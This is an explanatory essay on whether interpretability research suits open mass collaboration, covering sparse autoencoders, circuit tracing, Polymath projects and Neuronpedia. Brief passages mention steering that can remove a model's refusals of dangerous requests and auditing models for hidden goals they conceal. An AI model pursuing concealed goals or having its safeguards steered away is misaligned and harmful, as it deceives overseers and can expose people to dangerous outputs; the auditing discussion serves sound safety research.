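# Interpretability research as open mass collaboration: organisation, benefits, failures and dual-use costs

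## What interpretability research produces and what open collaboration means

Interpretability research tries to find out how neural networks work by studying their internals as well as their outputs. The field exists because nobody writes a network's behaviour by hand. Developers design a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, and the finished model can translate text or write code in ways its developers cannot fully describe. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what people know about how they do it.

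Open mass collaboration is research that anyone may join and that many people, mostly strangers to each other, carry out in public. Much open-source software was developed this way, and some mathematicians have tried it on unsolved problems. Interpretability looks like a candidate because it has very many small things to examine and much of its material is free to download, but whether it is a good one depends on what the work consists of.

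### One prompt in a small model

Gemma-2 (2B), a small language model from Google DeepMind with about two billion weights, completes the sentence "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) analysed how the model produces this answer, repeating on Gemma an experiment that researchers at the AI company Anthropic had run earlier.

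Weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers that the model's components produce while processing a particular prompt. Gemma first splits the sentence into ten tokens (words and punctuation marks) plus a marker for the beginning, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. In each layer, two kinds of component read these lists and add to them. Attention heads move information between positions, which is how something about "Dallas" can reach the position of "is", where the model predicts the next word. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, work on one position at a time and often supply stored facts. Because every component adds to a running total instead of overwriting it, researchers can work out how much each one contributed. The model uses the final total to compute a probability for every possible next token.

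Each MLP contains neurons, units that each produce one number per token. A single neuron tends to have a high activation for several seemingly unrelated concepts, which makes it harder to interpret than a neuron that is active only for Texas, for example. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents many more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share them. Barez and colleagues still treat this as a hypothesis, since neurons with several meanings can also arise when a model has enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

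Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a pattern of activations, usually spread across many neurons, that seems to stand for one concept.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The most common instrument for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. Researchers run the model over a large body of text, record the activations at one place inside it, and train the SAE on the recordings. Barez and colleagues give the standard objective, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

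$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mathcal{H}}\left[\,\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\,\right], \qquad z = E(h)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at the chosen place for one token, $\mathcal{H}$ is the distribution of such lists over the whole body of text, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over them. The encoder $E$ turns $h$ into $z$, which has one number for each feature, most of them zero. The decoder $D$ rebuilds the activations by multiplying each feature's number by that feature's pattern and adding up the results. The reconstruction error, $\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2$, is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The term $\lVert z\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $z$, and it penalises the SAE for using many features at once. The researcher picks $\lambda$, a positive number that sets how heavily this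 penalty counts against the reconstruction error. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

The penalty uses the sum of activation sizes because the number of active features, though more natural to penalise, changes in jumps. Its slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, which gives no guidance to training by small adjustments. Using the sum has side effects. It pushes activations down even when a feature is plainly present. It also means an SAE can lower the penalty without using fewer features, by making the numbers in $z$ tiny and the patterns in $D$ correspondingly large. Researchers prevent this by holding every pattern at length one. Some newer variants drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest features for each token.

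The full set of features is called a feature dictionary. Dictionaries get large because the list $z$ is often 32 or more times as long as $h$. The one Hanna and colleagues used on the Dallas prompt has 2.5 million features. They built it with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the same activations.

The objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*) but has no term for meaning, and researchers dispute whether the resulting features are units that the model uses. Interpreting a feature means collecting the texts on which it is most active and writing a short label for it. For example, Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing model internals, shows a feature from a larger Gemma model with the label "mentions of the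 city of Dallas", which was written by a language model.

### From features to a circuit

A circuit is a group of connected components that carry out an identifiable step of the model's computation. To find the one behind "Austin", Hanna and colleagues computed how strongly each active feature pushed each later feature and the final answer up or down. They pruned the weak links and sorted the remaining features into groups by hand. A group of features for Texas, which the prompt never names, lay between "Dallas" and "Austin" in the circuit.

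The diagram doesn't show how the model computes its attention patterns, so it cannot explain why information moved from one word to another. It also leaves unexplained whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, which it represents as "error nodes".

A diagram of this kind is a hypothesis. One way to test it is steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. Hanna and colleagues traced a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the Texas activations by −4 and raised the California ones to ten times their original value. In their chart, which words the prompt slightly differently, the probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 0.303. This is decent evidence that the Texas features carry the intermediate step,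 though such a strong intervention pushes the model well outside its normal range.

Researchers can also trace neurons instead of features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for the same question in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, without using a dictionary. Their program picked out 257 neurons, from which they selected 23 by hand. These 23 fell into the same six groups that Anthropic's researchers had reported, and steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. On most of a set of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single neuron could make the model name the state instead of the capital.

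### What comes out of the work

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, break this kind of research into three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what the parts do, and validate the descriptions. The Dallas study went through all of them. Along the way the field turns out several kinds of product:

- Labels for features, which people or language models write.
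- Feature dictionaries, which are files that anyone with the matching model can load.
- Circuit diagrams, usually for one prompt at a time. The forum post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* puts the work at about two hours per prompt for an experienced person, a figure its author took from a Neuronpedia podcast.
- Tools, such as circuit-tracer itself or TransformerLens, a software library which, as Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe it, lets researchers store, edit or replace activations in the middle of a run.
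- Methods, for example a way of training SAEs or of computing the links in a circuit.
- Findings about particular models, such as the Texas step in Gemma-2 (2B).

These products differ a lot in how many people could usefully work on them. Labelling the 2.5 million features of that dictionary, at one minute each, would take one person around twenty working years, but the work is easy to divide among many people. It is not obvious that the work of inventing the transcoder could have been divided at all.

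Interpretability researchers also build on one another's work. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), a method for locating where a model stores facts, uses Google's Gemma-2 (2B), another group's dataset and editing code, the circuit-tracer library, a dictionary of 426,000 features by Piotrowski and Hanna, and a modified copy of Anthropic's diagram viewer. Its own software was released under a permissive licence. Strangers therefore already share a good deal, but this is still some way from working together on one project.

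### Three meanings of "open"

"Open" has three separate meanings here. Open participation means anyone may join the work. Open data and tools means anyone may download and reuse the dictionaries, code and weights. Open publication means anyone may read the results.

A project can have one without the others. A team inside Google DeepMind made Gemma Scope, a collection of feature dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models. Anyone may use the files, but only the team made them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tracing method publicly on the web, but readers could not download the 18-layer language model whose circuits it shows. In May 2025 Anthropic released code for the method "so that anyone can build on our research" (Anthropic, 2025). The code runs on models that other organisations have published. It became the circuit-tracer library, which is also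 at least partly open to participation, as Hanna and colleagues thank outsiders who sent in changes and invite more.

Cooperation can also be wide without being open to everyone. Apollo Research combined the views of Sharkey and colleagues, nearly thirty authors from companies, universities and non-profits, into a text that is free to read. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode jointly wrote an overview of circuit research, which Lin (2025) announced on Neuronpedia's blog in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. Goodfire and Anthropic organised an invitation-only meeting in the same month, but one participant, the Stanford researcher Christopher Potts, put his discussion paper, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), online to start a wider debate. Conversely, a company could let anybody label features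 on its website and keep the labels to itself.

Open mass collaboration requires open participation by definition. In practice it also needs the other two kinds of openness, because volunteers can do little with models they cannot load or results they cannot read.

### Who does the work, and on which models

In late 2026 the field includes universities, companies, non-profits and individuals. The survey by Barez and colleagues has authors from Oxford, Edinburgh and Tel Aviv universities, from companies such as Anthropic and Martian, and from the non-profits EleutherAI and LawZero. The catalogue on Neuronpedia adds OpenAI, Alibaba and Fudan University, and it also lists individuals. David Chanin, for example, has dictionaries there for the recent models Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3, so making a dictionary does not always take a big laboratory.

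How much of a model outsiders can study depends on whether its weights are public. Anyone can download and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and whoever has the weights can record every activation. Neuronpedia's list of such models includes Gemma 4 from Google DeepMind, Qwen 3.6 from Alibaba, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, and gpt-oss from OpenAI. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the company keeps the weights, and the public sends in text and gets text back. Some companies have both kinds of model. OpenAI and Google keep their flagship models closed but publish the weights of others.

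Findings about how a closed model works internally therefore come from its owner or from people the owner gives access. In *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, the essayist haleymoller complains that the company selling the product is then also the main one explaining it, and notes that Anthropic's post on "emotion concepts" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a "Try Claude" button at the top. The button is not evidence about the quality of the research, but readers without access to the weights cannot repeat the analysis, which is a more serious problem.

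How much this limits outsiders depends on whether findings carry over from one model to another. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for a weak version of that idea, in which different models arrive at similar algorithms, and much less for a strong version, in which their internal representations converge. Results from the Dallas prompt are consistent with this. Researchers found a Texas step in Anthropic's model, in Gemma and in Llama, but in different components, so a list of neurons from one model could not have been reused for another. Volunteers working on open-weight models can probably produce methods and hypotheses that are useful for closed ones, but their labels and diagrams are likely to apply only to the model they came from.

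Publishing all this also carries risks. The steering that changed Austin to Sacramento works on other behaviour too, including a model's refusal to help with dangerous requests, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their tool could help people produce harmful outputs. Knowledge of how models work may also help developers build stronger ones. The question is which parts of interpretability research gain enough from mass collaboration to justify these risks, and which would do as well, or better, in smaller and more closed groups.

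## How volunteers divide a research problem

Labelling 2.5 million features is easy to divide among volunteers, but it is hard to see how anyone could have divided up the invention of the transcoder. Most research falls between these extremes. Mathematicians have been testing since 2009 how far volunteers can share a research problem. They worked on public blogs, so anyone can still read most of what they wrote as they worked.

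### Gowers's question

On 27 January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge, asked on his blog whether "massively collaborative mathematics" was possible. He accepted that some jobs suit a large group, such as the search for record primes, which used idle time on thousands of volunteers' PCs. That search splits into parts that can be done independently. Gowers was asking whether one, two or three people is really the best number for problems that do not split naturally.

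Gowers saw two possible advantages in a crowd. The first is that if a solution needs a lucky idea, more people give more chances of having one. When each of $N$ people independently has a probability $p$ of having the idea, the probability that at least one does is $1-(1-p)^N$, which is 63% for a hundred people with a 1% chance each. The real figure would be lower because people who read the same comments are not independent. The second advantage is that different people know different things. Nielsen, in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*, a response to Gowers's essay, described small conjectures that take one researcher weeks but the right specialist a few minutes. Finding that specialist usually takes as long as solving the problem, unless the researcher can ask everybody at once.

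Gowers proposed twelve ground rules. Comments should be short, and half-formed or probably wrong ideas were welcome. Participants should not work alone for a fortnight and return with ten polished pages. Technical work should take the form of a module, meaning a result that others can use without understanding its proof. He hoped that a big idea would break down into small ones, so that no single person had to think very hard.

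Nielsen found some support for this in open-source software. The number of contributions that change $l$ lines of code falls roughly as $l^{-1.13}$, so one-line changes are the most common. But large contributions still supply most of the code, and Nielsen only guessed that small ones matter for momentum and morale.

Later projects turned the rules into a standard layout, described in the polymath blog's *General polymath rules*. Each project has a research thread, where active participants try out ideas, and a separate discussion thread, where they post summaries and casual visitors can ask questions. A wiki holds the settled results, notation and longer calculations. The ideal comment is a "quantum of progress", meaning one new insight, posted at the point where somebody else could take over. Participants may still think about the problem alone, but they should tell the others first.

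Gowers did not expect the format to work for every problem. He thought people would keep good ideas about the Riemann hypothesis to themselves and would not bother with very minor problems. According to Scientific American's *Project Polymath*, famous conjectures may also be a poor fit because experts already know all the blind alleys.

### Polymath1

Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem for the first project. The theorem is about a many-dimensional version of noughts and crosses. For any fixed side length of the grid and any fixed share of its cells, say 1%, every set containing that share must include a complete line once the grid has enough dimensions. Mathematicians already had a difficult proof that used ergodic theory, a field that studies systems evolving over time. Gowers wanted an elementary proof, at first only for a special case.

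The project went faster than Gowers had expected. Comments were flooding in within 24 hours, according to *The "Bounded Gaps Between Primes" Polymath Project* (Polymath, 2014), a retrospective by participants in a later project. One early commenter was a high school teacher in Arizona (Mathematical Association of America, 2009). After six weeks Gowers announced a convincing outline of a proof, whose method covered the full theorem as well as the special case. Writing up the proof took about six months.

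By late March of that year, the project had drawn more than 1,000 mathematical comments, but only 23 people had made notable contributions, according to a count by Nielsen cited by the sociologist Barany (2010), in *‘[B]ut this is blog maths and we’re free to make up conventions …’*. Emmanuel Kowalski, a number theorist who joined a later project, thought this was closer to an ordinary collaboration, except that anybody could step in at any time.

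The collaboration also took a lot of organising. Participants numbered their comments so that others could refer to them, and Gowers and Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, started the numbering in each new thread at a new multiple of 100. They split the discussion between their two blogs, wrote summaries, and kept pointing out which ideas looked promising. Barany judges that the participants could not have absorbed more than twenty posts a day without this work.

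So the answer to Gowers's question was a qualified yes. About two dozen people solved a problem that nobody had divided up in advance. But two of the world's leading mathematicians sorted the ideas, and the participants knew from the start that the theorem was true.

### Prime gaps as a production line

Polymath8 took on a problem that came apart much more readily. According to the twin prime conjecture, infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, as 11 and 13 do. With $p_n$ for the $n$th prime, the quantity of interest is

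$$H_1 = \liminf_{n\to\infty}\,(p_{n+1}-p_n),$$

or, in words, the shortest distance that turns up infinitely often between one prime and the next. The conjecture amounts to $H_1 = 2$. Until 2013 nobody could prove that $H_1$ was finite at all. In May of that year news spread that Yitang Zhang, a little-known mathematician, had proved that it is at most 70,000,000.

Zhang's proof relies on admissible tuples. An admissible $k$-tuple is a list of $k$ increasing whole numbers that, for every prime $p$, misses at least one of the possible remainders on division by $p$. The triple (0, 2, 6) is admissible, but (0, 2, 4) is not. Its remainders on division by 3 are 0, 2 and 1, so one of $n$, $n+2$ and $n+4$ is always a multiple of 3. Zhang showed that for $k$ = 3,500,000, an admissible $k$-tuple slid along the number line lands on at least two primes infinitely often. Those two primes cannot be further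 apart than the tuple is wide, so its width is an upper bound on $H_1$. Anyone could therefore lower the bound by finding a narrower tuple or by making the proof work for a smaller $k$.

Within about two weeks, three mathematicians had separately lowered the figure to 63, then 59.9, then 59.5 million. Others began posting improvements under a blog post by Scott Morrison, the last of the three, and in June the participants agreed to turn the effort into a Polymath project. 梦晨 (2026) reports in *陶哲轩：假如AI早来20年，张益唐还在刷盘子* that Tao wanted to turn the race into a collaboration because time pressure was leading authors to cut corners in explaining and checking their work.

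The participants soon formed five groups. Two worked on separate estimates of how evenly primes spread over the possible remainders, and a third combined these into a single estimate. A fourth fed it into a sieve, a method of weighting numbers so that likely primes stand out, and obtained a value of $k$. The fifth searched by computer for the narrowest tuple of length $k$. Tao compared the arrangement to a factory production line. When one group improved its estimate, later groups could use it to set a new record, and for several weeks the numbers fell daily.

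| Step in 2013 | Tuple length $k$ | Bound on $H_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang's proof | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 |
| Narrower tuples of the same length | 3,500,000 | 59,470,640 |
| First numerical improvements to $k$ | 2,947,442 | 48,112,378 |
| A better weighting function in the sieve | 34,429 | about 390,000 |
| Constants from a preprint by János Pintz | 26,024 | about 280,000 |
| End of June | below 1,000 | below 7,000 |
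| Final result of the first phase | 632 | 4,680 |

Dividing the problem also let people join who could not have followed the whole proof. Andrew Sutherland, a specialist in computation at MIT, joined because the search for narrow tuples was a self-contained puzzle. Philippe Michel and three colleagues contributed a better version of one of the estimates. Michel thought they would probably have forgotten about such a technical improvement if the project had not existed. The finished paper ran to 163 pages, and no participant had needed to understand all of it during the research. One participant, Wouter Castryck, was uncomfortable co-authoring a proof he did not know in every detail.

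In late October, while the participants were proofreading, James Maynard announced a bound of 700, which he quickly revised to 600. He had worked alone, returning to his own idea from several months earlier for changing the sieve. His bound did not need the new estimates of how primes are distributed that three of the five groups had been producing.

Maynard then joined the others for a second phase. They made his code faster and ran it on bigger computers, which lowered the bound from 600 to 300. At this stage they were working on $M_k$, a number that measures how efficient the sieve is for tuples of length $k$. In the notation of *Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis, 2026), the method works when $M_k$ exceeds 4. The project calculated 3.986 for $k$ = 53, which was just too low, and 4.002 for $k$ = 54. Slightly enlarging the class of weighting functions helped bring $k$ down to 50. The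 narrowest admissible 50-tuple has width 246, and the participants stopped there after about eight months.

The project lowered the bound from 70,000,000 to 4,680 by improving every part of an existing argument, while the simpler argument came from one person, Maynard. But the project also contributed new ideas. Tao, who was leading it, had begun to reach similar conclusions independently, Maynard had been reading its posts while he studied Zhang's work, and its second phase produced new sieve techniques. Volunteers who are each improving part of an argument probably have little reason to look for a different one, so it helps if some capable people work outside the project. When the project began, some people objected that it might discourage others from working on the problem, and it nearly kept Maynard away. He recalled that he had meant to avoid anything too close to it.

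The bound of 246 stood for twelve years. In August 2026, Stadlmann (2026) lowered it to 240 in *Bounded gaps between primes*, after two years of work without AI. This was the smallest improvement possible, since 240 is the width of the narrowest 49-tuple. Within days, the AI companies Axiom Math, Anthropic and OpenAI announced bounds of 212, 188 and 186. The OpenAI researcher Weijie Su told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that he did not consider 186 a major mathematical breakthrough, since the work still used the existing sieve. *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), a manuscript that GPT-6 Astra wrote with prompts from Romyar Sharifi, is dated 4 September.

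AI systems can now take a known method and tune it to improve a publicly tracked number in days or weeks, which is the kind of work that suited the Polymath8 crowd best. The incentive to work in the open may also be weakening. Gowers argued in 2009 that a public, dated record would make people afraid not to share an idea. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), fears that researchers will now stop sharing promising directions because even a rumour of one can set off a massive AI effort.

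### Who writes the posts

Statistics published in 2022 cover the five Polymath projects that had led to peer-reviewed papers (numbers 1, 4, 5, 8 and 15). Each had 57 to 199 contributors and 545 to 3,363 posts. In four of them, the most active 10% of contributors wrote about 80% of the posts. In Polymath4, the most active 20% wrote that share.

The occasional contributors may matter more than their own output suggests. The group compared the number of people who posted each day with the number of posts, both averaged over a week, and found that posts grew as users to the power 1.46. When the number of users doubled, posts rose by a factor of about 2.75 ($2^{1.46} \approx 2.75$), or nearly 40% more per person. The core members also wrote more when more occasional contributors were around. This is a correlation, and an exciting result could both attract occasional contributors and make the core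 members write more.

The group also looked for innovative posts, defined as those whose mathematical vocabulary differed from earlier posts and resembled later ones. In projects 1, 4 and 8 the most active members wrote more of these than their number of posts would predict, but in project 5 the least active members did. An organiser therefore can't tell in advance who will supply the useful idea, which is a good argument for keeping a project open to everyone even when a handful of people do most of the work.

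None of this measures progress. Gergely Harcos, another participant in Polymath8, posted several proofs of an inequality that turned out to be false, and each counts as a post. The sample is also favourable. By 2022 there had been sixteen projects, and the group left out the rest because contributors had abandoned them early. The typical Polymath project did not end like the first or the eighth, though even a failed project can produce useful ideas. A separate paper used ideas from Polymath7, which had stalled.

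### An experiment designed in public

Interpretability researchers have to run experiments to find out who is right, whereas a mathematician can check a comment by thinking about it, so neuroscience is a useful comparison. The Allen Institute in Seattle runs OpenScope, which records from thousands of neurons in mouse brains for outside scientists. When several proposals turned out to concern predictive processing (roughly, how the brain anticipates what it is about to perceive), the organisers decided to design one shared experiment.

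*A community-designed experiment tests open questions in predictive processing*, an organiser's account in The Transmitter, describes how the organisers opened a shared document that compared existing experiments with existing theories to find out which data were missing. They advertised it on social media and gave everybody full editing rights. Over a year, more than 50 scientists joined and left more than 1,900 comments, enough to exceed the software's limit. When participants disagreed about what a paper had shown, they tagged its authors, who often came and answered. The organisers spent hours each day reading and summarising.

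The document became a review article, which modelling papers such as *Local learning is all you need* (2026) now cite. It also became the basis for an experiment on whether the brain switches between ways of predicting as the context changes. Recordings began in April 2025. Volunteers helped analyse the pilot data and revise the design.

The account is by someone with a stake in the project and covers only pilot recordings, so it doesn't show whether fifty people designed a better experiment than five would have. It does suggest that an empirical science can be divided the way this project was, with the crowd working on the question, the design and the analysis while the Allen Institute made all the measurements. Volunteers studying an open-weight model can share the measuring too, but if the model is closed, the company would have to do it.

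### What made the work divisible

Sutherland and Maynard gave overlapping explanations for why Polymath8 had gone so well. The problem split into nearly independent parts, so when one group got stuck, another could carry on. Everyone could follow progress by watching a number. Small improvements were worth making, and several were always within reach. The work fitted into short sessions, which mattered to Maynard because he was travelling a lot. Sutherland also credited the problem's fame, which made recruiting easy, and a leader who understood how the whole project fitted together.

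He said these features were sufficient in this one case, not necessary in general. Polymath1 supports this, since it had no natural parts and no numerical measure of progress. The neuroscience project had no such measure either. The organisers of both projects seem to have made up for this with a great deal of work, so the features may be best understood as reducing the coordination a project needs.

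The bound on the gap in Polymath8 was also an unusually reliable measure of progress, because any smaller bound with a valid proof is progress by definition. Most scores in interpretability are proxies. Volunteers who compete to improve an SAE's score on its training objective, for example, could produce dictionaries that score well and explain little.

### Four interpretability tasks

These conditions come from mathematics, and applying them to interpretability is an extrapolation.

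Labelling features meets nearly all of these conditions. Each feature is a separate job that takes about a minute, and a finished label is useful even if nobody writes another. The task lacks a good metric, because a count of labels measures effort, not accuracy. Organisers could test whether a person who reads only the label can pick out which new texts activate the feature. The main doubt is whether the work is worth volunteers' time, since language models already write labels for Neuronpedia and a label loses most of its value when researchers replace the dictionary or the model. Volunteers would probably do more good by checking a sample of the machine-written labels and working on the features whose labels fail the test.

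Replicating a circuit looks like a better use of volunteers. Organisers can divide the work by prompt and by model, and an experienced person can trace one prompt in an evening. Steering gives a measurable result, such as how far the probability of "Austin" falls when someone suppresses the Texas features. A failed replication is also informative if everyone follows the same protocol. The organisers would have to set in advance how strongly to change the activations, because a volunteer who can keep raising the multiplier until the answer flips can "confirm" almost anything. They would also have to decide what counts as the same circuit, since the Texas step sits in different components in different models. Volunteers group the features by hand, so at least two people should trace each prompt without seeing each other's diagram. Designing this protocol would be similar to the work the neuroscientists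 did in their shared document.

Inventing a new decomposition method is hard to divide among volunteers. Until somebody has the idea, there is no work to share out, and a new method may change which number is worth improving, much as Maynard's sieve made most of Polymath8's production line unnecessary for the bound on prime gaps. Polymath1 is a reason not to rule out a crowd, but it worked as an open conversation among a couple of dozen capable people, with two exceptional ones guiding it. Once a method exists, many people can share the work of trying variants, tuning settings and testing it on more models, as when Polymath8 lowered the bound from 600 to 246. AI systems may soon do much of this work too.

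Auditing a model for a hidden goal, an aim it pursues but does not reveal when asked, is the hardest of the four to judge. Organisers can divide the search by giving each volunteer a block of features or a type of prompt. Gowers's argument from luck applies because one success is enough and others can check it, for instance by steering the suspected features. Online crowds can be good at this kind of checking. When a researcher claimed in 2010 to have proved that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science, mathematicians who examined the argument on blogs and the Polymath wiki reached a strong consensus that its errors probably could not be fixed.

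Volunteers who use the same dictionary will miss the same things, so a hundred of them will find far less than a hundred independent searchers would. A hidden goal might also show only when someone combines several weak clues, which is less likely when the search is divided into blocks. The searchers also have no metric that shows whether they are getting closer. If they report nothing, the organisers can't tell whether the model is harmless or the search failed. Organisers can plant a goal in a practice model and count how many teams find it, but this tests the auditors and their methods, not what the real model contains. For a real audit, volunteers could usefully collect leads, and a small group with time to see them all together could follow them up.

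## What interpretability researchers have built and shared

Interpretability researchers have already opened two of these tasks to the public. In 2020 a small group invited strangers to help trace the circuits of a vision model, and in 2023 a website turned labelling neurons into a game. Neither effort lasted much more than a year. The collection of tools, dictionaries and labels that researchers publish for one another has since grown very large, mostly without public contributions.

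### The Circuits thread and Microscope

InceptionV1, a model that recognises what is in a photograph, has about 10,000 neurons. The editors of Distill, an online machine learning journal, thought this was few enough for a group to work through. In March 2020 they launched a collaboration to try to find out what each neuron did and how it connected to the others.

The editors divided the work by publishing it in small pieces. Each article in the "thread" could cover a single circuit or a small family of features, an unusually narrow topic for a machine learning paper. Anyone could join the discussion in a Slack channel, where newcomers could ask for a small project to start on. The thread's existing authors decided which articles to add. If they disagreed, an uninvolved editor decided.

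Nine articles came out over the next thirteen months, according to the dates in *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's index of its later circuits research. One sorted all the neurons in the first five layers into families. Another studied neurons that detect curves, and a follow-up explained their connections well enough for the researchers to build a network by hand that did the same job. Rebuilding an algorithm is a harder test of understanding than steering, because someone who had misunderstood the algorithm probably couldn't rebuild it.

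OpenAI supported the thread with Microscope, a website with pictures of what each neuron responds to in eight or nine vision models (the announcement gives both numbers). Every neuron had its own link. For example, a researcher might suspect that neuron 447 in one layer of InceptionV1 detects cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector. The researcher could link to all three so that others could examine them and dispute the claim. The links also identified which of the five versions of InceptionV1 the researcher meant. OpenAI reported that Microscope cut the time needed to inspect a neuron from minutes to seconds, and that generating the pictures for a whole model can take hundreds of GPU hours.

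Anyone could join the thread, but few people wrote for it. Its citation lists nine authors, six of whom also worked on Microscope at OpenAI.

In July 2021 the journal itself stopped. Its volunteer editors explained that they were burnt out (Distill, 2021). They had often spent 50 hours or more improving an early article, and they had to coach authors whose work they might later reject. This doesn't fully explain why the thread ended, because its last articles had come out about three months earlier and the editors allowed existing threads to continue. The main authors had probably moved on to other work. By December 2021 Chris Olah, one of the nine, was publishing research on circuits in language models with colleagues at Anthropic, in the company's own series. The thread had depended on a handful of people staying interested in InceptionV1.

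### The labelling game

In 2023 OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write labels for the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller, older language model. Contractors also wrote labels for comparison, and Bills (2023) thanks them in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. That summer Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, used OpenAI's data and code to start Neuronpedia, at first as a reference work on the neurons of the smallest GPT-2 model.

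To test whether volunteers could write the labels, Lin built a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players read texts that activated a neuron and described what the texts had in common, and a language model scored each description. Players contributed more than 10,000 labels. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's.

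This is a respectable result for a game that required no technical knowledge. But the players only roughly matched GPT-4, at least as scored by a language model, and GPT-4 can do the task without a game to keep volunteers engaged. Lin had hoped to use the project to train models that could explain neurons accurately, so from the start the volunteers were helping to automate their own task.

Neuronpedia closed the game in early 2024, under the direction of the researcher Joseph Bloom. Lin said the game served one part of one research question, while researchers had many other needs. The site began hosting feature dictionaries instead, and opened an interface that let other people's programs look up features and steer models.

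### What automated labelling left for people

By March 2025 Neuronpedia had more than 50 million labels, about 5,000 times as many as the players had written, so language models must have written nearly all of them.

The older method of labelling features gives a language model some texts on which a feature was highly active, along with the activation for each token, and prompts it to describe the pattern. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, added two lists to this evidence, one of the tokens that the feature makes the studied model more likely to produce and one of the tokens that come directly after those where the feature is most active. The old method had described one feature as a mixture of locations, political words and code. The tokens that this feature promoted were all cities, and its new label is "cities". Claude 3.7 Sonnet had labelled another feature "citation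 numbers" because it could not detect that the next token was always 8, and the new label is "say 8".

Lin ran the new method on ten layers of a Gemma 2 dictionary, with about 16,000 features in each layer. He thought the method might miss subtle patterns across longer texts. If it does, someone will presumably improve the instructions and run it again. Asking volunteers to relabel 160,000 features every time the method changes would not work.

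Machine-written labels also get better as language models do. Neuronpedia's page for one GPT-2 feature shows an attempt by GPT-3.5, which found no clear pattern, and a later label by GPT-4o-mini, "references to blog posts and articles". But researchers have generated labels faster than they have checked them. A small Gemini model labelled one Gemma 3 feature "URLs starting with `://www`", and Neuronpedia lists no score for that label.

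In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that does not need example texts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models. The verbalizer turns a list of activations into ordinary English, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activations from the English alone. This resembles an SAE with a paragraph of text in place of the list of features. Anthropic's researchers used such an autoencoder to find the training data that had made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answer some English questions in other languages. The verbalizer sometimes makes things up, and Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked readers to contribute a reliable benchmark for this problem that would be hard to game.

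AI agents, first used for labelling, now run whole experiments. Zach Goldfine, who was learning interpretability from an online course, wrote scripts and instructions that let a coding agent replicate a published paper on a model of the user's choice. The user types one request, and the agent runs the experiments and submits the results to a shared collection. Goldfine used these tools to draft a replication of Anthropic's work on emotion concepts on six open-weight models, each with between one and nine billion weights. Outsiders don't have Claude's weights, so this is the closest they can come to repeating the original analysis. David Chanin, who develops SAE software, also had Claude try to improve SAEs on its own, using a benchmark of 16,000 artificial features for which the right answers are known.

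Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) include both projects in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* and note that a few dollars and a good prompt are often enough to build a tool or start research. This weakens the case for asking volunteers to replicate circuits, which had looked like one of the better uses of a crowd. If an agent can follow the protocol, people are more useful for writing it, choosing which findings to test and checking the results.

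Volunteers may also bring ideas from other fields. Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences and machine learning, borrowed a systems biology technique for finding small wiring patterns that recur in a network and applied it to circuit diagrams. Lin and colleagues thought AI agents were especially unlikely, "for now", to try this sort of thing. A month later, Lin and Chanin listed several tasks for readers without much experience and asked them not to simply paste a task into Claude or Codex and send back the output. A volunteer who does only this adds nothing, since Lin and Chanin could do it themselves.

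### Shared tools and data

In March 2025 Lin released Neuronpedia's code and its data, more than four terabytes covering 11 models, 60 million features and three billion recorded activations. Anyone can now run a private copy of the site with their own model. By October 2026 Neuronpedia listed 40 models and more than five terabytes of data.

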